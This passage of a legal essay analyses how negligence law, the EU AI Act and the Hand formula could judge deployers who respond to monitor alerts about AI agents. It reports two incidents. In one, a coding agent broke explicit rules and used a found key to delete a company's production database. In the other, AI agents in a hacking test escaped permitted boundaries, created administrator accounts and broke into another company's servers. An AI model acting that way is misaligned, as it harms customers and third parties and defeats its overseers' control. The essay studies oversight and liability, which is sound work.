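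Ferguson's factual claim seems too strong. At PocketOS, the agent broke explicit safety rules, although it used only the access it had found. OpenAI's agents reached the internet by a route the company had not allowed. But Ferguson's conclusion does not depend on that claim, because a company can be responsible for giving an agent excessive access even if the agent disobeyed its instructions.

His record suggests that he would treat alerts as evidence of what a company knew. In a 2024 dissent about an AI writing service, he argued that a company whose product has lawful and unlawful uses should be liable only if it knows or has reason to know that the recipient will use it to break the law. An alert about a particular customer could give the company that reason. These are one official's views, and no court has to follow them.

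Some US senators want Congress to go further. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* describes a bipartisan proposal to hold both makers and users of advanced models civilly and criminally liable for the misuse of these systems. It would affect deployers as well as developers if Congress adopted it.

### Telling, being able to stop, and stopping

| What the law requires | Provision | Who must comply | Current position |
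|---|---|---|---|
| Telling someone | AI Act, article 26(5) | Deployers of high-risk systems | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Telling someone | AI Act, article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems, and sometimes deployers | Formally applies, but perhaps to no system yet |
| Telling someone | AI Act, article 55 | Providers of models with systemic risk | Applies; reach over internal models disputed |
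| Telling someone | California's SB 53 | Frontier developers | Applies |
| Having the power to stop | AI Act, article 14 | Providers of high-risk systems | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Having people with authority to oversee | AI Act, article 26(2) | Deployers of high-risk systems | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Stopping | AI Act, article 26(5) | Deployers of high-risk systems | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |

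The Product Liability Directive and section 1714.46 fall outside these groups because they affect who pays for harm but don't prescribe a response to an alert. Article 26(5) is the only provision in the table that expressly requires stopping, and it allows a person to make that decision. No provision in the table requires an automatic stop of the kind European law requires of trading firms.

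## What reasonable care could require of a deployer

Most deployers do not trade shares, build cars or run systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk, so how much they must do beyond sending an alert depends on the ordinary duty of reasonable care. The best-known American test of reasonable care comes from a case about a barge that sank with nobody on board.

### The Hand formula

On 4 January 1944, the barge *Anna C*, loaded with flour, was moored at a Manhattan pier. Two men from a tug adjusted her mooring lines, and soon afterwards she broke loose and hit a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in her hull. Two tugs nearby had pumps that could have kept her afloat, but nobody was there to notice the leak because her bargee, whose job was to look after her, had gone ashore 21 hours earlier.

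In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), Judge Learned Hand of the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered whether a barge owner had been careless in leaving the barge unattended. He said this depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the gravity of the injury if it did (L), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Under his test, someone who omits a precaution is negligent if B is less than P multiplied by L.

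Tugs were constantly moving barges around that crowded wartime harbour, so the court held that the owner should have had a bargee aboard during daylight working hours. It left open whether the bargee also had to be aboard at night, since "the barge must not be the bargee's prison". It also held that tying up a barge properly does not always excuse leaving her unattended. Similarly, alerting a human might not automatically excuse a deployer for omitting another sensible precaution.

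Hand treated the collision damage and the sinking damage separately. A bargee could not have prevented the collision, because the men from the tug would have ignored any protest about the lines. But he could have called for help before the barge sank, so the owner recovered only two-thirds of the loss from the sinking. In the clinic example, someone suing over the earliest deletions would likewise have to identify a precaution other than a prompt response, such as a limit on bulk deletions.

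### When few others take the precaution

The Illinois hospital case relied on *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an earlier Second Circuit opinion by Hand about industry custom. In March 1928, two tugs towing coal barges passed the shelter of the Delaware Breakwater in fair weather, and each lost a barge in a gale off New Jersey. An official broadcast had forecast stronger winds that evening, but neither tug had a working radio to receive it.

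The tugs' owner followed common practice. According to an excerpt of the opinion that Whitney reproduces for an economics course, only one company supplied its tugs with radios, and the others relied on sets that belonged to the crew. But a good radio was cheap, and the court found the tugs unseaworthy without one. Hand wrote that some precautions are "so imperative that even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

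That ruling concerned seaworthiness, but courts now also cite it in negligence cases. Custom still has some weight, since Hand suggested in the barge case that it might settle whether a bargee had to stay aboard at night.

Deployers of AI agents have few settled customs to cite, so a court might also look at what leading companies consider necessary. After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI called for safeguards that "operate at the speed of the AI agents themselves". A claimant could quote that against a company that relied on an engineer to read messages.

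### A worked example

Suppose a deployer's monitor sends 50,000 alerts a year, and five of them concern actions that would each cause $500,000 of harm. These figures and those that follow are invented to show how the formula works.

If the deployer only sends alerts, people fail to prevent the harm 40 per cent of the time, which means two harmful incidents a year, costing $1 million in total. If software instead pauses the agent at every alert until someone has checked it, the failure rate falls to 5 per cent. Some failures remain, perhaps because a tired engineer sometimes restarts the agent by mistake. Expected losses fall to $125,000 a year, so the pauses save $875,000 a year.

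At $10 a pause, 50,000 pauses cost $500,000. That is less than the $875,000 they save, so a deployer that omitted them would fail Hand's test. At $20 a pause, they cost $1 million, and the deployer could reasonably omit them. The break-even cost is $17.50 a pause.

But the deployer could pause only at the most serious tenth of the alerts. If the monitor ranks alerts well enough that this tenth contains four of the five harmful ones, 5,000 pauses at $20 each cost $100,000 and save $700,000.

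| Policy | Expected harm per year | Harm plus pauses at $10 each | Harm plus pauses at $20 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts only | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Pause at every alert | $125,000 | $625,000 | $1,125,000 |
| Pause at the most serious tenth | $300,000 | $350,000 | $400,000 |

Pausing only at the most serious tenth of alerts is the cheapest policy whether a pause costs $10 or $20. Even at $10, pausing at the other 45,000 alerts as well would cost $450,000 more and save only $175,000. At $20 a pause, a claimant therefore loses by arguing that the deployer should have paused at every alert, but has a strong case that it should have paused at the most serious ones.

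The result depends on how accurate the ranking is. If it were no better than chance, the top tenth would contain one harmful alert every two years. Pausing at all the alerts in that tenth would save $87,500 a year and cost $100,000.

### What the formula leaves out

Hand wrote only that the algebra would "possibly" make the idea clearer. Judges usually instruct jurors to consider a reasonable person rather than an equation, and few deployers could fill in the numbers. A company with five harmful alerts this year might have two or eight next year, and it has no record of harms that have never happened. Htin adds that AI systems fail in opaque and unpredictable ways, which leaves the burden of overseeing them largely undefined.

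The formula also treats a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $1 billion loss the same as a certain loss of $1 million, although the larger loss might bankrupt the deployer and leave its victims unpaid. It weighs a patient's health against a company's convenience as if both belonged to the same person. Some scholars prefer to base negligence on corrective justice, the idea that wrongdoers should repair the wrongs they do to particular people. On that view, a company that knowingly left a patient in danger could not excuse itself just by showing that it saved money overall.

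Finally, the formula tests one precaution at a time, so it is less useful for deciding whether the deployer should have run the agent at all.

### Six factors

No court has adopted a list of factors for judging a response to an AI alert, but the following should probably matter, because each would change the numbers in the worked example.

The speed of the harm determines whether a person can act in time. If an agent can do the damage in nine seconds, alerts will fail nearly every time rather than 40 per cent of the time. If a person has two hours to respond, the failure rate depends mostly on how the deployer has organised its staff.

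When harm can be reversed, the loss is smaller and people have longer to respond. If the deployer can restore deleted files the next morning, an overnight alert may be enough. Nobody can undo the leak of a password or a medical record, though a company can at least change the password.

Frequent false alarms strengthen the case for an automatic stop because they make people more likely to miss a genuine alarm, as some of the hospital studies suggest. But they would also trigger many needless stops, so the best response is often a stop that covers only a few dangerous actions.

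Stopping an agent that tidies files overnight does little harm, while stopping one that orders urgent medicines could injure someone. In deciding whether to stop an agent, a deployer should count the harm to customers and patients, even if it would never have to pay for that harm.

Prior similar events make the next one more likely and easier to foresee. A deployer's own near misses are the best evidence, but well-publicised accidents elsewhere also count.

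The recipient's authority affects how quickly an alert can lead to intervention. An engineer who has to wake a manager for permission to pause the agent may lose the time the alert saved.

Speed and irreversibility probably matter most together, because the combination can make even a perfect alert useless. The PocketOS incident involved both, at least on the day.

### PocketOS and the missing undo button

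PocketOS makes software that car-rental businesses use to manage bookings. Its founder, Crane, described what happened on 24 April 2026 in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test environment when it found an access key. PocketOS had created the key to manage web domains, but it also gave full control over the company's account at Railway, its cloud host. Railway's system deleted the production database on a single command, without asking for confirmation.

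The newest backup Crane could find was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived at rental counters to collect cars, and the businesses had no record of them. Railway later recovered all the data, according to the company's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Crane confirmed the recovery, 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* reports. The deletion therefore caused disruption and emergency work but no permanent loss of data.

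If a rental business sued PocketOS, it could point to precautions that did not depend on anyone reading an alert. PocketOS could have kept a recent backup with another provider. Crane himself quotes Railway's documentation, which warned that wiping a volume (Railway's unit of storage) also deletes its backups. He also lists earlier incidents in which Cursor agents deleted files, sometimes despite explicit instructions. A Cursor team member acknowledged one of these incidents in December 2025. PocketOS had put rules against destructive commands in its project settings, but the earlier incidents suggest a reasonable deployer would not have relied on written rules alone.

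PocketOS could answer that it was a small company using a leading model and a tool whose maker advertised protection against destructive actions. It did not know that a key for managing domains could delete a database. Abdelwahab partly supports this defence. Abdelwahab lists Railway keys with narrower powers, so Crane is wrong that every key had unlimited power, but Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's design did not make the choice between keys obvious. PocketOS's defence is therefore reasonable on the key but weaker on the backup.

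Railway did not deploy the agent, but its handling of deletions is also relevant. When customers deleted a volume through its website, Railway kept the data for 48 hours and emailed them a link to restore it. The agent's command had no such delay. Eleven days before the PocketOS incident, another customer, antjanlaban (2026), reported in *Postgress volume lost* having deleted the wrong volume with the same command. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent, as the documentation stated. A person apparently made that mistake, but it showed that one wrong command could destroy a customer's production data.

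Railway announced on 1 May, in *Undoable volume deletes* (2026), that the 48-hour delay now applied to the command as well. The rule on later safety measures might prevent a claimant in some courts from using this change to prove carelessness. But the claimant would hardly need it, since Railway already had the delay on its website and so knew how to build one. Railway could reply that its customers' automated scripts relied on commands taking effect at once, and that its documentation had warned customers. Under the reasoning in the Texas tyre case, the warning would be one factor for a jury to weigh.

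The 48-hour delay gives the email's recipient time to click a link and reverse the mistake, instead of only learning that the data is gone. A deployer can therefore sometimes let the agent continue, rather than stop it automatically, if the agent's actions stay reversible until a person has had time to answer the alert.

### OpenAI's decision of 27 June

The OpenAI staff who let the ExploitGym run continue on 27 June had far more time to act than PocketOS did, since the intrusion into Hugging Face began two weeks later. A claimant would argue that a pause would have caused little disruption, because OpenAI suspended its cybersecurity tests from 5 to 7 July and could evidently manage without them. A pause in June would have given staff time to find the administrator accounts that the agents had already created, and perhaps to learn what another team had seen in May. The possible harm was serious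 and hard to reverse, since agents trained to break into computers were already moving around an internal network.

The claimant could also ask who had authority to stop the run. OpenAI reports that on-call staff "advised" against it, which leaves it unclear who decided. The company now plans to specify who can pause a run, isolate a system or approve a restart. It also plans to list behaviours that staff must escalate, including attempts to get round boundaries and unauthorised coordination between agents. The June responders had found signs of both, and such a list would have taken very little effort to draw up in advance.

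OpenAI's best reply on burden is that Hand's formula should compare the burden of all the pauses a rule would require, not just one, with the harm they would prevent. A test of hacking skill will keep producing alerts about hacking, so a rule that required a pause on 27 June might have required one every day. The public does not know how many similar alerts OpenAI received or how many were harmless, so nobody outside the company can make this comparison.

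OpenAI could add that the tests benefit the public by showing which safeguards a model needs before release. It would still have its arguments on foreseeability and causation.

The claimant seems to have the better argument that someone senior should have reviewed the findings before the run continued. It is harder to prove that reasonable care required ending the run, and harder still to prove that ending it would have protected Hugging Face.

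### Can negligence law expect constant attention?

In *Negligence and AI's Human Users*, Selbst (2020) considers how the law should treat a doctor who ignores the wrong alert, or a driver who does not retake control in time. A court could demand unusually close attention, which would discourage people from using the technology. Or it could accept that reasonable people have ordinary limits, which would leave more injured people without compensation.

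Negligence law already holds people liable for momentary lapses of attention that everyone has. Selbst compares this to a small pocket of strict liability in a fault-based system. Such pockets are tolerable because they are exceptions, but lapses of attention could become the main cause of accidents when people supervise machines.

Selbst wrote mainly about software that advises a person, who can reject obviously bad advice. An autonomous agent may act before anyone sees what it is about to do. This makes it more important to examine how the company planned the work, as well as the individual's lapse. A deployer that expects to miss 40 per cent of serious alerts can plan for that, even though an engineer cannot know which alerts they will miss.

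Htin argues that the law can require people to do what they cannot reliably do. If a hospital uses AI because it detects patterns that doctors cannot see, doctors can hardly verify its findings by looking at the same image. A regulator that imposes such a requirement is, in Htin's words, "effectively mandating a breach of duty", and the nearest person takes the blame.

Htin would hold deployers liable if they put a person in charge without designing the work around human limits. Deployers might have to make users record their own judgement before seeing the system's, or train staff on how the system fails as well as how it works. Htin also proposes that when AI causes a harm nobody can explain, courts should presume the developer was negligent unless it can show it followed a recognised process for managing risk.

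The argument that oversight is impossible gives deployers little excuse. If no engineer could have answered an alert in nine seconds, the deployer can be criticised for relying on an alert. Limiting how many records an agent can delete is also much easier than checking every output, the burden that Htin describes as approaching infinity.

### Surprising failures

A deployer or developer may argue that nobody could have predicted a failure. Abungu (2026) argues in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* that this defence should be harder for developers to use when an autonomous agent causes personal injury. Abungu reasons that developers choose designs that work well but are hard to interpret, so they should not benefit from the resulting unpredictability.

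Under this proposal, courts deciding whether a duty exists would ask about broad categories, such as injury from a malfunctioning agent, rather than the exact chain of events. They would still consider foreseeability in detail when deciding breach and proximate cause, the limit on liability for remote consequences. An alert is mainly evidence of breach, so it would matter about as much as it does now. The proposal would help the clinic's patient in a claim against the company that built the agent. It fits less well when the defendant only bought the agent, because the buyer did not choose the design.

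Ramakrishnan proposes a negligence doctrine that would help claimants at the breach stage. It resembles product liability's existing malfunction doctrine, which lets a jury infer a defect from the way a product failed. A claimant could reach a jury without further evidence of carelessness if an AI model behaved much as a person committing a crime or an intentional tort would, or clearly fell short of legitimate expectations of safety.

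Breaking into another company's servers looks like a good example of the first kind of behaviour. If Hugging Face sued over it, and the court accepted that its losses were of a kind the law protects against, Ramakrishnan's doctrine would let the case reach a jury without relying on the June alert. OpenAI could still persuade the jury that it had taken reasonable care. The proposal is about developers, but if a court extended it to deployers, getting a case to trial would depend less on what an alert log contained.

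### The case for strict liability

Strict liability would remove most of the dispute about alerts, because the deployer would pay for the harm however carefully it had responded. Ramakrishnan cites Renee Henson, who defends strict liability for catastrophic AI harm by treating AI as an abnormally dangerous activity. Gabriel Weil also argues for strict liability for advanced AI.

In the worked example, where each pause costs $20, a careful deployer spends $100,000 on pausing at the most serious alerts, and $300,000 of harm remains. Negligence law leaves the victims to bear that harm because the deployer took reasonable care, while strict liability makes the deployer pay for it, bringing its total to $400,000. Pausing at those alerts is still the cheapest policy, so in theory both systems encourage the same precaution. But only strict liability compensates all the victims and spares them from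 having to prove which precaution was missing. It also gives a deployer reason to run fewer agents if the remaining harm exceeds the profit.

Htin objects that strict liability could discourage innovation and damage open-source development. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence partly because it takes better account of benefits to outsiders. A company that tests a model's hacking skills may help to protect people who never pay for the test. Strict liability would make the company pay for any harm the test caused without crediting it for that benefit.

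Negligence seems a sensible default standard for an ordinary deployer if courts examine the whole arrangement for responding to alerts. The case for strict liability becomes much stronger if they look only at whether an engineer was attentive when the alert arrived.

### Automatic stops can cause harm too

The Philadelphia trial that delayed four patients' treatment shows that stopping is not always safe. A stop can also affect people unconnected with the original problem. On 20 May 2026, Google Cloud blocked Railway's account and took Railway's platform offline, according to a note added to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* (2024). Whether a person or software imposed it, that one block interrupted Railway's whole service.

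Any harm caused by a pause belongs in Hand's formula as part of the burden. Suppose most pauses in the worked example cost $10, but one in 10,000 causes an extra $100,000 of damage. The average cost per pause is then $20, so pausing at every alert is no longer justified, though pausing at the most serious tenth of alerts still is.

This objection is therefore strongest against broad stops. Pausing deletions while letting clinics read their files would protect the records with little disruption. An agent that controls a continuous process may need to hand over to a simpler system or finish the current step before it stops.

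### Would liability discourage monitoring?

A deployer that monitors its agents creates evidence that can be used against it. Selbst quotes Michael Greenberg and Susan Ridgely's warning that drug-alert software may increase doctors' risk of a malpractice claim because it records which alerts they ignored. Ramakrishnan finds the wider problem especially disturbing because society relies heavily on AI developers to discover the risks of their own systems.

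The tugboat case offers a partial answer. The tugs could not receive the forecast, which left no ignored warning on record but was also why their owner lost. A deployer that avoided monitoring could lose in the same way if a reasonable deployer would have monitored. A deployer that switched off its monitor after seeing bad results would be in an even worse position, as U.S. Bank was when it stopped testing its limits.

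A claim is easier to prove when the deployer dismissed an alert than when it had no monitor. A log entry such as "mass deletion, 2.01, dismissed" is simple to explain to a jury. If there was no monitor, the claimant probably needs expert witnesses to prove that the company should have had one and that it would have caught this particular failure. Some deployers may therefore still benefit from monitoring less, at least until monitoring becomes so common that its absence looks suspicious.

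Legislatures could reduce that advantage. According to Htin, a Texas statute already gives a safe harbour from liability to developers who follow a recognised risk-management framework. A similar rule for deployers could make monitoring a condition of protection, though a weak framework would protect companies that monitored badly. Ramakrishnan doubts that any change to liability rules can solve the problem and calls for government or independent experts to check that developers investigate the risks.

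### Hindsight

Ignoring an alert looks foolish once the alert has turned out to be genuine. Htin describes how this hindsight can lead a court to reason circularly that because an accident happened, someone must have failed to take a precaution. Htin thinks this risk is worse with AI because even experts often cannot reconstruct why a system failed.

Alerts can reduce this problem as well as cause it. A log that preserves exactly what the engineer saw lets a jury judge the engineer's decision on that information. The jury should also hear about the harmless alerts, because jurors who see only the alert that mattered can easily forget how rarely an alert leads to a harmful action. In the worked example, an engineer who opens an alert has a one-in-10,000 chance of finding one.

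The best protection against hindsight is evidence of what other people decided before anyone knew the outcome. In the tugboat case, four other tows heading north had put in at the breakwater that day, at least three after their masters had heard the morning forecast or its equivalent. Hand remarked that courts seldom have such evidence from impartial experts facing the same circumstances. A court could seek similar evidence by showing the alert, mixed with harmless ones, to engineers who do not know what happened. If most of them would have let the agent run, letting it run was probably reasonable.

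### Records that could show care

A deployer would be most convincing if it had recorded its reasoning before the accident. For each dangerous power it gives an agent, it could write down whether it relies on an alert, a delay or an automatic stop, and why. It should roughly estimate the potential harm and the cost of stopping, and set a date to review those estimates. A company that rejected automatic stops because they would cost $20 each should be able to explain how it reached that figure.

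The deployer should also keep evidence that its arrangements work. A drill can measure how long it takes to pause the agent after an alert at three in the morning. A test restoration can show whether a backup exists, is recent and would survive the deletion of the original. PocketOS learned these things about its own backups only after the event. A list of the agent's access keys should state what each key can do, as well as why the company created it.

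A company's records of near misses are useful if they include what it changed afterwards. Without that, they mainly prove that it knew about the danger. The company should also record cases where stopping an agent did harm, because a jury will more readily accept a decision not to stop an agent if there is evidence that stopping has injured people or disrupted their work.

Following a published standard can also help a deployer show reasonable care. Htin suggests the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, or the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, and argues that courts should treat compliance as initial evidence of care. The standard would still have to address the failure in question, because a certificate for good general management is weak evidence that anyone could pause the agent at 2.01.

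The most valuable record may be one of why someone let an agent continue after a genuine alert. It should include what the person saw, which dangers they ruled out and how, who approved the decision, and what new fact would make them stop the agent. If OpenAI's staff wrote such a note on 27 June, it would be better evidence of reasonable care than anything the company has published about that decision.
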